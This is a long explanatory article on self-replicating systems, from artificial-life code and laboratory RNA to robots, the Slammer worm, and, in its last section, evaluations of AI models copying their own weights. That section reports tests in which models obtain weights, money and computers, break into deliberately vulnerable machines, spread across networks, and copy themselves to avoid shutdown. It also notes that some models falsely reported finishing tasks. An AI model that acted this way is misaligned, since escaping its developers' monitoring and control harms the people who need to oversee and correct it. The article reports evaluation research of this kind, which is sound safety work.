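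Replicators sometimes improved after a takeover. In one experiment, programs of 16 bytes ran on a simulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor. The first replicators copied themselves through the processor's stack, and several kinds coexisted. Later replicators used instructions that copy a whole block of memory, and they displaced the earlier ones. These improvements were in copying, much like those in Tierra, and a 16-byte program has little room to develop anything else. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described their evidence for increasingly complex dynamics as anecdotal and left open how much complexity such systems can produce.

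Two of the 2024 paper's researchers took part in a follow-up that changes the explanation of how the replicators arise. The 2024 paper had credited mostly interaction and self-modification rather than random mutation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a replicator as soon as it appears, before any takeover. Interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million tests, compared with 29 million when drawing entirely random strings. But when the researchers made instructions more common among the random bytes, the figure for random strings fell to 450,000, and adding one more helpful byte value lowered it to 94,000. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread.

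They also blocked the soup from repeatedly combining copied pieces into larger ones. Replicators still appeared, though they no longer took over. Their appearance is therefore weak evidence that the soup was assembling complex programs from simpler parts. Whether replicators appear seems to depend more on how short they can be. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the 2024 team managed to write is 60 bytes long. No replicator arose in billions of SUBLEQ executions, even though one placed in the soup by hand would often take over.

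### The search for open-ended evolution

Artificial life researchers are looking for what they call open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity, and notes that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), part of the difficulty is that most definitions require people to choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated. The problem is old, and Standish reported that about six of the 14 open problems agreed at the seventh Artificial Life conference concerned it directly or indirectly.

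Replication alone doesn't seem to produce open-ended growth in complexity. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compares 262,144 rules for cellular automata and finds a correlation of −0.002 between whether a rule supports self-replication and how open-ended its behaviour appears. The open-endedness score comes from an AI model and measures visual novelty, so it could miss a new function that looks unremarkable. Still, if replication naturally led to endless novelty, some correlation should appear.

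*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a model in which the complexity of simulated technologies accelerates past the model's ceiling of 10,000 under some settings. Under others, growth starts late, proceeds slowly and happens in very few runs. Growth requires constant disturbances that create room for improvement, and enough resources to find and adopt larger designs. Complexity here is a quantity in an abstract model of culture, so the result identifies conditions under which growth might continue but does not show a machine acquiring thousands of new abilities.

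Researchers have also begun to put language models into these worlds. TerraLingua is an ecology of language-model agents that have no preset objectives. In *Digital red queen* (2026, cited in *Evolving Many Worlds*, 2026), Kumar and colleagues used language models to evolve programs that fight each other in the game Core War. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so it can propose several coordinated changes at once and skip useless intermediate designs, which removes one of the main obstacles in Avida. Using a language model also makes it hard to tell whether a new ability came from evolution or from the model's training. This question applies equally to AI systems that rewrite their own code.

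So far, nobody appears to have shown a population of artificial replicators that keeps gaining functional complexity without levelling off.

### Why most runs level off

Ray noted that Tierra's physical environment is simple. Memory is the same everywhere and processor time arrives steadily, so a program can do better only by using less processor time to copy itself or by exploiting its neighbours. He hoped that exploitation would keep creating new problems to solve, since each program's adaptations change the environment for the others. It did so for several rounds, but the problems all concerned copying, which even a short program does well. Selection then favours the shortest program that works, because it takes the least time to copy. Spiegelman's RNA strands shrank in the test tube for the same reason, so the effect is not limited to software.

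Standish proposed a different kind of limit. Most simulations use pseudo-random numbers, which a short program generates from a starting value. Anyone with the simulator and that value can reproduce the whole run, so its total complexity can't exceed what was there at the beginning. Living things have access to true randomness. The argument holds for description length, apart from the few bits needed to specify how long the run lasted. It places little limit on functional complexity, because a short program can generate a machine that does many things.

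A common reply is that the runs were too small. Ray's longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions, enough for about 3.5 million births if each took as many instructions as copying the ancestor. One of the 2024 experiments with random code executed that many instructions in about a second. An Avida population could have had about 57 million births, but producing one gram of Drexler's imaginary replicators would take 5 × 10¹³, nearly 900,000 times as many. Events too rare to occur in any simulation so far could occur in that gram if the machines made copying errors and survived them.

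Extra births help only if selection can preserve partial progress. In principle, 16 mutations could have turned Avida's ancestor into a program that performs EQU. If each mutation had to produce one particular instruction out of 26, and selection didn't preserve the first few while the rest were missing, the chance of getting all 16 together would be about 1 in 4 × 10²². The real odds are better because many different programs perform EQU, but 900,000 times as many births might still not be enough. A longer run also wouldn't have helped a population that had already collected every available reward.

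Life on Earth is a much larger run of evolution, in a much richer environment. Yet *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that, by several measures, the fossil record of the last 550 million years shows almost no growth in complexity after a large jump at the start, in the Cambrian period. Living things kept multiplying throughout this plateau. Fossils preserve bodies far better than behaviour, so these measures probably miss the growth of intelligence.

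## Self-replicating molecules, cells and robots in the laboratory

Physical replicators have to work with real materials and energy rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Chemists, biologists and engineers have made several kinds, but they always supply part of what the replicator needs, and how much they supply varies widely. Some "self-replicating" molecules need a chemist to supply a purified enzyme, while a bacterium builds all its own machinery from food.

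### Viral RNA that lost its genes

The best-known case is Spiegelman's viral RNA, which shrank in the test tube. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) wanted to know what RNA molecules would become if they only had to multiply as fast as possible. They used RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and the virus's own copying enzyme, replicase. They repeatedly moved a small sample into fresh ingredients, gradually shortening the interval from 20 minutes to 5 to favor the fastest copiers. Each of the 74 transfers diluted the RNA about 12.5 times, so the population must have doubled about 270 times.

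After the fourth transfer, the RNA no longer produced infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83 per cent of its length. The enzyme also made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each strand was only about a sixth as long, it made strands 15 times as fast. The molecular weight that Mills and colleagues measured corresponds to a strand of roughly 500 units. The often-quoted figure of 220 seems to belong to a shorter strain from later work.

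The final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognizes, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. It could lose the replicase gene and still be copied because every new tube already contained the enzyme. Another review, *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, points out that the RNA therefore did not really replicate itself.

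Spiegelman's group also ran transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and was more resistant to the chemical. Selection can therefore improve a molecule as well as shorten it, but the resistant RNA gained no new function beyond being copied in the presence of the chemical.

### Copying from ready-made halves

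In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, made RNA replicate without any protein. They used two RNA enzymes, each about 70 units long. Each joins two loose fragments to make the other. The population doubled in about an hour and could keep growing as long as someone added fragments. A version from 2013 doubled in 20 minutes. Joyce called it the first case outside biology of molecular information becoming immortal, according to Chemistry World's *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory*.

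Lincoln and Joyce then mixed 12 different pairs and let them compete for fragments. Occasionally an enzyme picked up a fragment from another pair, which produced a new combination that could also replicate. After 77 doublings the new combinations had driven all the original replicators to extinction, according to Discover's *Chemicals That Evolve in the Lab May Simulate Earth's Earliest Life*.

Joyce's replicators evolve, but within a very small space of possibilities, because only two of their sections can vary. If each of the 12 pairs contributes one version of each section, there are 144 possible combinations, and specifying one takes just over 7 bits. Joyce told Scientific American that his molecules were not alive because they could only optimize a function that the experimenters had designed, whereas in life "novel function can be invented out of whole cloth."

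Closure is low too, as it is for NASA's hypothetical robot that "replicates" by inserting a fuse. A strand of 70 units contains 69 bonds between neighbouring units. The parent enzyme makes one of them, and the experimenters made the other 68 when they prepared the fragments.

Ned Seeman, Paul Chaikin and their colleagues at New York University took a similar approach with DNA. Their replicators are pairs of tiny rafts, each a long DNA strand held in a flat shape by shorter strands. A pair attracts two matching loose rafts, ultraviolet light bonds these to each other, and heat releases them as a new pair. *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (He, Sha and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 7 million copies after 24 cycles, an average of 1.93 times as many in each cycle. The team also made two versions that copied best at different acidities,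 and could choose which one took over by changing the acidity.

*DNA and the origins of life in micaceous clay* mentions a later experiment, near the end of Seeman's life, that added mutations. One kind of raft pair occasionally produced a different kind, which could make more copies per cycle and took over in about six generations. But the researchers had designed both kinds beforehand and supplied the rafts for both, so the "mutation" switched the population from one existing design to another.

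### One RNA becomes a network of five

The best evidence so far that physical replicators can become more complex without a designer comes from Japan. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used an RNA that carries the gene for its own replicase. They put it in microscopic droplets of water in oil, with the ribosomes and other components that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make proteins. Every five hours, for 240 rounds, they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard so that droplets merged and split. To keep up with the dilution, the RNA had to double more than 550 times.

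Copying errors produced RNAs that encoded altered replicases. Other errors deleted part of the replicase gene, which produced parasites that relied on a neighbour's enzyme, much as parasites in Tierra relied on a neighbour's code. For most of the experiment, lineages rose and crashed. In roughly the last 50 rounds, five lineages coexisted fairly steadily, and three of these still carried a working replicase gene.

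The researchers then tested which replicase could copy which RNA. The experiment began with one RNA that copied itself. By round 120 there were two such RNAs, or hosts, which did not copy each other, and a parasite that relied on the replicase of one of them. By round 228 there were three hosts and two parasites, and one host's replicase could copy all five RNAs. Another host had its own replicase but depended largely on that one. One parasite could use the replicase of only one host, while the other could use those of all three.

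Functional complexity rose here, because the population contained more kinds of members and they depended on one another in more ways. Two further runs that branched off at round 76 also produced several coexisting lineages, with different mutations. So the result was repeatable, though all the runs share the same early history.

The rise was limited, however. Every interaction in the network concerns copying, and no RNA acquired any other function. When Mizuuchi and colleagues started a new culture with one representative of each lineage, one of the five soon disappeared, while the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. It is also unclear whether the network would have kept growing, since it had the same five lineages for the last 50 rounds.

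Spiegelman's RNA and the Japanese RNA were both copied by Qβ replicase, yet Spiegelman's became simpler while the Japanese RNA became more complex. A likely reason is that Spiegelman supplied the enzyme, so carrying the gene for it only slowed his RNA's replication. In the Japanese experiment, the enzyme had to be made from the RNA itself. RNA that lost the gene became a parasite, able to multiply only in droplets where other RNA still carried it. Selection therefore favoured RNA that kept the gene and adapted to the parasites.

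Parasites may even help a network grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* compared small networks in simulations. Those with a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than those with only hosts.

*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) describes an experiment that began with two cooperating RNAs, one carrying the gene for a replicase and the other the gene for a metabolic enzyme. A longer molecule carrying both genes, like a primitive chromosome, evolved from them. Longer RNA takes longer to copy, so shorter molecules would have outcompeted it in Spiegelman's tube. In compartments it has an advantage, because any droplet that inherits the molecule after a division gets both genes. The researchers supplied both genes,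 so evolution combined two existing functions but did not produce a new one.

### RNA that copies RNA

All the RNA in these Japanese experiments relied on proteins and ribosomes from bacteria. Origin-of-life researchers want to find a ribozyme (an RNA that acts as an enzyme) that can copy any RNA sequence, including its own. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* describes slow progress. In 2001 the best ribozyme could add 14 units to a strand. By 2013 one could make a strand of more than 200 units, longer than itself, but it could not copy its own sequence.

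One obstacle to copying RNA is that a new strand sticks to the strand it was copied from. Once separated, the two rejoin within seconds or minutes, but a ribozyme needs hours or days to make the next copy. In *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) found that building blocks of three nucleotides coat the separated strands and keep them apart until the ribozyme can link the blocks together. The researchers separated the strands with acid and heat, neutralized the acid, and then froze the mixture to −7°C, so that copying took place in the salty liquid between the ice crystals.

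The team ran up to 40 of these cycles on short RNAs with a random middle section. Shorter products replaced the full-length ones, and their numbers grew by about a third in each cycle. Allowing for dilution, some multiplied as much as 60,000-fold. As with Spiegelman's RNA, the molecules became shorter as they multiplied exponentially. The ribozyme could copy a fragment of itself but not the whole, so the team had to add more of it whenever they diluted the mixture.

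The ribozyme that comes closest to copying itself is QT45, which has just 45 units. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues found its ancestor among about 10¹³ short random RNAs and improved it through 18 rounds of selection (*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, 2026). To copy RNA, an enzyme first makes a complementary strand and then uses that strand as a template for a new copy of the original. QT45 can do both steps, but so far only in separate reactions. For the second step, the researchers had to supply a six-unit building block as well as the usual three-unit ones, because otherwise the ribozyme stuck to its complementary strand.

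QT45 also copies itself extremely slowly, with only about 0.2 per cent of the possible strands complete after 72 days. Its half-life is about 117 days under the team's standard conditions, so roughly a third of the ribozymes would fall apart within 72 days, and it breaks down far faster than it reproduces. Its accuracy of about 94 per cent per unit is barely enough for its length. Gianni and colleagues calculated that working versions would make up less than 0.5 per cent of a population copying itself at that accuracy, in line with the error threshold. At 97.4 per cent, which another ribozyme has achieved, the share would be about 12 per cent.

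QT45's small size matters because it suggests that RNAs able to copy other RNAs are much more common than chemists had assumed. The design is still new, and further selection may improve it. But *Brave new RNA world(s)* describes systems of this kind as "far from open-ended evolution", and the yields support that description.

### A cell with a minimal genome

Living cells have much higher closure than any of these molecules. To find out how few genes a cell needs, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues cut the genome of a *Mycoplasma* bacterium from 901 genes to 473 (*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, 2016). The resulting cell, JCVI-syn3.0, is named after the J. Craig Venter Institute, which made it. Its genome of about 531,000 base pairs was smaller than that of any natural cell known to grow independently in the laboratory. At two bits per base pair, this is 1.06 million bits,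 slightly less than the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*.

The researchers did not know exactly what almost a third of the genes (149 of 473) do. They had found by trial and error that the cell grows badly or dies without them. This is a small example of people building a replicator they do not fully understand, though they had copied those genes from nature and did not lose control of the cell.

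JCVI-syn3.0 needs a rich broth and takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the version that still had 901 genes. In this case, removing genes slowed replication. A cell that makes its own enzymes and membranes cannot lose as much genetic material as an RNA that is supplied with its enzyme. The researchers synthesized only the genome and put it into a living *Mycoplasma* cell, which supplied the first ribosomes and the membrane.

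Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, let a close relative with 493 genes evolve for 2,000 generations. Removing genes had more than halved the cell's fitness, meaning its success in competition with the original bacterium, but the cell regained all of it as it evolved. By this measure, the minimal cell adapted 39 per cent faster than the original bacterium did. The gains were in growth, and the cells acquired no notable new ability.

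A bacterium with a full genome has evolved a new function in the laboratory. In a long-running experiment, 12 populations of *E. coli* lived on a little glucose in a solution that also contained citrate, which this species normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate after about 31,500 generations, while the other 11 had not. Later work traced the change to an extra copy of an existing gene that had landed beside a different genetic switch. The new function was therefore rare and depended on a gene that the bacterium already had.

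Other researchers are trying to build a cell from purified parts. A good test is whether a mixture of ribosomes, enzymes and DNA can replace its own proteins. In *A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell*, Lavickova, Laohakunakorn and Maerkl (2020) kept such a mixture working for more than a day while it remade several of the enzymes it needs. They fed it continuously through a tiny reactor and supplied the ribosomes, which are much harder to make. As of 2025, no group had reported a cell built entirely from nonliving parts that could keep growing and dividing. Such work might lead to mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror-image molecules. AI systems have designed working virus genomes, but a virus needs a living cell to copy it.

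### Cubes, printers and frog cells

Unlike cells, mechanical replicators are easy to understand but make little of what they need. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues, 2005) describes robots built from 10-centimetre cubes. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and a small computer with the full building plan, and can swivel along a diagonal cut. A tower of four cubes bends over, picks up new cubes from fixed places on the table, and stacks them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The table supplies electricity, and a person puts out the cubes.

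The tower only arranges four ready-made cubes, and all the difficult manufacturing goes into making them. Hod Lipson, one of the robot's designers, later worked with a new group of colleagues on robots that grow by attaching more parts to themselves. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), bar-shaped modules with magnetic ends combine into a pyramid, which then adds another bar as a walking stick. With the stick, it moved downhill about two-thirds faster. This machine gains an ability as it adds parts, but it does not reproduce, and it too depends on finished modules.

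RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, makes some of its own parts. *RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) puts the share at about half, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. The printer cannot make its motors, electronics or metal rods, and it cannot assemble itself, so a person has to buy the other parts and put it together.

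A closure of one half overstates how close a RepRap is to full self-replication, because counting parts gives a plastic bracket the same weight as a microchip. The brackets it prints are simple shapes, while a single microchip requires a factory with thousands of specialized suppliers. If closure were measured by the number of different industrial processes the machine can carry out, it would be tiny.

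People nevertheless made RepRaps multiply. The 2011 paper estimated that there were about 4,500 after two and a half years. If all of them descended from one machine, that is 12 doublings, or one every two and a half months. The printers also improved quickly, because owners changed the design and shared their changes online. Prusa Research, a Czech company whose printers grew out of RepRap, has used hundreds of its own machines to print plastic parts for new ones. People still designed the improvements, and demand from buyers determined how many printers were made.

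Some humanoid robot companies hope to automate more of this work. In 2025 the American company Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil announced plans to use Apptronik's robots in the factory that would build more of them. Robots on the assembly line could raise closure in the final stages of production without making any of their own chips, magnets or batteries.

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes an unusual kind of copying in frog cells. The team took skin-forming cells from frog embryos, which clump together into swimming balls known as xenobots. When the team put these balls in a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells, the balls pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimmers, which could then gather more cells if the team added them to the dish.

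Ordinary balls produced at most two generations. An AI program searched simulations for a better shape and found one like the video-game character Pac-Man, with an open mouth that collects more cells. With this shape, copying continued for up to four generations. But the researchers had cut the mouth by hand, and the offspring, which did not inherit it, were balls again. The copying therefore passes on almost no information beyond what is already in the loose frog cells, each of which has a complete genome and the machinery it needs to live.

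### Placing atoms one at a time

None of these systems is an assembler of the kind Drexler imagined. A free-living assembler would need mechanosynthesis, among other things, and that field has recently advanced. Scientists have moved single atoms with microscopes for more than three decades, mostly by sliding them across a surface or knocking them off with electricity. In 2026 the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies published two papers on building structures through controlled mechanical contact. Both list Freitas and Merkle among their co-authors.

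The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. In the company's "inverted" version, a flat silicon chip replaces the tip. The surface below carries molecules designed to stand upright on three legs. Each molecule is both a probe that images the chip and a tool that can react with it.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used tools that hold a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The procedure runs as follows:

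1. A voltage removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip and leaves two reactive sites.
2. Another voltage removes the tool's iodine cap, which exposes the carbon.
3. The operators line up the chip with the tool and turn the voltage off.
4. They push the two together and pull them apart, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time, and take an image after each attempt.
5. When the carbon bonds to the silicon, pulling back snaps its bond to the tool, and the carbon pair settles across the two sites.

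The operators then move to a fresh tool for the next pair. On a clean site, they succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They placed nine pairs (18 carbon atoms) in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms. The largest structure they assembled this way contains two such chains side by side. Multiplying the success rates of its four steps gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing it without a mistake.

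The second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes removing atoms. On bare silicon, the same tool released its carbon only about half the time, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The researchers replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more strongly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in all 100 at 77 degrees above it. They used it to carve patterns by removing about ten atoms. They could also pick up stray silicon atoms left on the surface by an earlier step, an early form of error correction.

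These are advances in control, since the operators choose both the location and the type of bond. Reliability is still far below what a replicator would need. A run of 100 successes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, whereas Drexler's minimal assembler would make one error in 100 million operations. At the 93 per cent success rate for placing carbon, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand.

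Neither paper gives a speed in atoms per second, but the repeated pushing and imaging suggests that the process is slow. Drexler had assumed a million atoms a second. At one atom a minute, a pace assumed here only for illustration, placing the 20 million atoms in his minimal assembler would take 38 years.

The system makes none of its own parts, so its closure is zero. Chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, and each tool delivers one pair of carbon atoms before the operators move on to another. The microscope works in a near-perfect vacuum, and all its parts come from normal factories. So far it has made small patterns that stay attached to a silicon surface. To build one of its own tools, it would have to place several more kinds of atom, build up a rigid three-dimensional cage, and detach the finished molecule. It would then have to make every other part of a machine with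 all these abilities.

### The systems compared

The table lists what each system copied and what its makers had to provide. The last column is about functional complexity, not the number of copies.

| System | What it copies | What people supply | How long it ran | Functional complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiegelman's viral RNA, 1967 | An RNA strand | Replicase, RNA units | 74 transfers, about 270 doublings | Fell |
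| Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes, 2009 | Two enzymes that make each other | Ready-made halves | 77 doublings | Level, with new combinations |
| DNA rafts, 2017 | Joined pairs of rafts | Finished rafts, light, heat | 24 cycles | Level |
| RNA in droplets, 2022 | RNA with a replicase gene | Ribosomes, other proteins, RNA units | 240 rounds, over 550 doublings | Rose, from one RNA to a network of five |
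| Short RNAs in ice, 2025 | RNA with a random section | Ribozyme, three-unit blocks, acid, heat | Up to 40 cycles | No new function, and length fell |
| QT45, 2026 | Its own strand and the complement, separately | Templates, short RNA blocks | One 72-day reaction for each strand | No evolution yet |
| Minimal *Mycoplasma*, 2016 and 2023 | A whole cell | Rich broth, first living host | 2,000 generations | Fell by design, then roughly level |
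| Robot cubes, 2005 | A tower of four cubes | Finished cubes, power | One generation shown | Level |
| RepRap printers, 2008 onwards | About half their parts, without fasteners | Motors, electronics, assembly, design changes | About 12 doublings by 2011 | Rose through human design |
| Frog-cell xenobots, 2021 | Swimming clumps of cells | Loose living cells | Up to four generations | Level |
| Atom-placing microscope, 2026 | Nothing | The whole apparatus | No generations | Does not apply |

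## Computer worms and AI models that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Unlike most laboratory replicators, it doesn't need anyone to keep it supplied. Several worms have spread uncontrolled on the internet, and network researchers measured one of the fastest in detail.

The worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading early on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which the company had already released a fix. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak from traffic that reached unused parts of the internet. The worm was 376 bytes long and infected at least 75,000 machines. In the first minute, the number infected doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable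 machines.

Each copy sent itself to random addresses, on average about 4,000 a second. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, about one attempt in 57,000 would succeed, and each copy would infect a new machine about every 14 seconds. Because each newly infected machine immediately starts sending copies, the number of infected machines would double in about ten seconds, close to the measured rate.

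Growth then slowed because more and more attempts went to machines that already had the worm, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve, and because the copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread. At the early rate per copy, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the combined rate levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million.

The worm ran short of targets only after infecting nearly all of them, so saturation protected no one. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The worm was a real replicator that multiplied faster than people could respond. Machines that already had Microsoft's fix were immune.

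The worm contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, and airlines cancelled flights. The same team reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm also disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals.

Slammer's author made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. Every copy, from the first to the last, had the same mistakes. The worm multiplied at least 75,000-fold without intelligence and without becoming more complex.

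### Testing the parts of self-replication

A language model consists of a file of numbers, called its weights, and software to run them. To copy itself without its owner's help, a model would have to obtain its weights, find a computer that can run them, pay for that computer or take it over, and keep the copy running once people start looking for it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, turned these requirements into a set of tests, described in *RepliBench* (2025). AISI ran seven leading models through 20 families of tasks in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

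| Capability | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled with the more realistic measures |
| Obtaining money and computers | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure at identity checks |
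| Replicating onto computers | Set up a working copy that can then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Set up control of a network of machines | Struggled |

AISI scored a model by its chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task families, or in 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a slightly better than even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A model trying to spread unnoticed might not get that many attempts.

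AISI intended the tests mainly to show what models cannot do. A model that fails at a necessary part of self-replication probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes every part might still fail to combine them. The scores may also understate the models' abilities, because some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks without taking any action.

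AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 families over time. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. For example, a model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI also reported no evidence so far of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

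### The claim that models had crossed a red line

A few months before RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that two AI systems had copied themselves. The systems used freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. One system produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The researchers also tested whether a system would copy itself to avoid being shut down, and whether it could start a chain in which each copy makes the next. They warned that self-replication might lead to "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

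Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters. It argued that earlier evaluations had missed this ability because they tested separate subtasks instead of the whole task.

Critics objected to how much the experimenters had provided. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* emphasized that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves. The researchers had also given them prompts and software tools for operating the computer. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another test of self-replication, argues that earlier experiments, including the Fudan group's, often ignored persistence and gave too little weight to limits on computing power and the money to pay for it.

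These objections show that the Fudan experiments and RepliBench measured different things, not that the Fudan result is false. Pan and colleagues showed that a model can work out how to copy itself and start the copy when it has suitable hardware and tools. AISI's RepliBench also tested whether a model could obtain and keep the hardware.

### Why copying the files is the easy part

A computer can copy a model's weights exactly and send them over a network like any other file. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, about 350 million times the size of the single 404-byte packet that carried the Slammer worm. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could send the packet in about 0.03 milliseconds and the model in about three hours.

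A large transfer is also easy to notice. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly makes this point about sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine.

Slammer could run on any machine it infected, but a large model needs far more memory and processing power than most computers have. The largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. For as long as it ran, an independent copy would need either money to rent a powerful enough computer or access to somebody else's. At the rental prices in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), one advanced processor costs about 50 to 100 dollars a day, so a thousand copies with one processor each would cost up to 100,000 dollars a day. A copy running on stolen computing power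 would last only until the owner found it.

The models in AISI's tests did best at obtaining money and computers, which may seem to contradict this, but the tests used simulated services with clearly defined steps. The models also failed completely at identity checks, which would keep them out of much of the financial system. They did worse at "replicating onto computers" because they had to set up a complete working copy that could repeat the process, rather than just transfer a file.

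### Experiments with spreading models in 2026

Researchers went further in 2026 by testing models that had to break into the next machine before copying themselves to it. One study, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), measured each stage separately. The AI agent found weaknesses about 80 per cent of the time, used them to get in about 53 per cent of the time, and then copied itself 88 per cent of the time. Copying was the most reliable stage, though the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for it. Multiplying the three rates gives about 37 per cent for the whole sequence.

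A replicator that succeeds in 37 per cent of its attempts can still multiply if each copy produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. Three attempts per copy give an average of 1.1 successors, which is just enough for growth. In a well-monitored network, a copy might not last long enough to make three attempts.

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published a similar experiment in May 2026. It instructed models to break into computers it had deliberately made vulnerable and start a working model there. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 gives the success rates in *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models copied themselves in 19 and 33 per cent of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both were installing Qwen rather than copying themselves, because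 their own weights are not public.

In the longest run, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It needed one instruction and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each of the three steps. Each copy made only one more, so the run did not demonstrate exponential growth. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

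Anthropic examined smaller models in October 2026 because anyone can download them and they don't need a data centre. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the company's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about 55 dollars each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

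In a separate test, the researchers put a model on one machine in a simulated network of eight and instructed it to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only model with public weights to complete the whole process. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole process. Anthropic estimated from the smaller models' past rate of improvement that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

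Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software had started the models, the models were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* also reports that the tests left out some security steps. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can organize its own copying than that it could get into protected machines. The forecast also assumes that small models will keep improving at the same rate.

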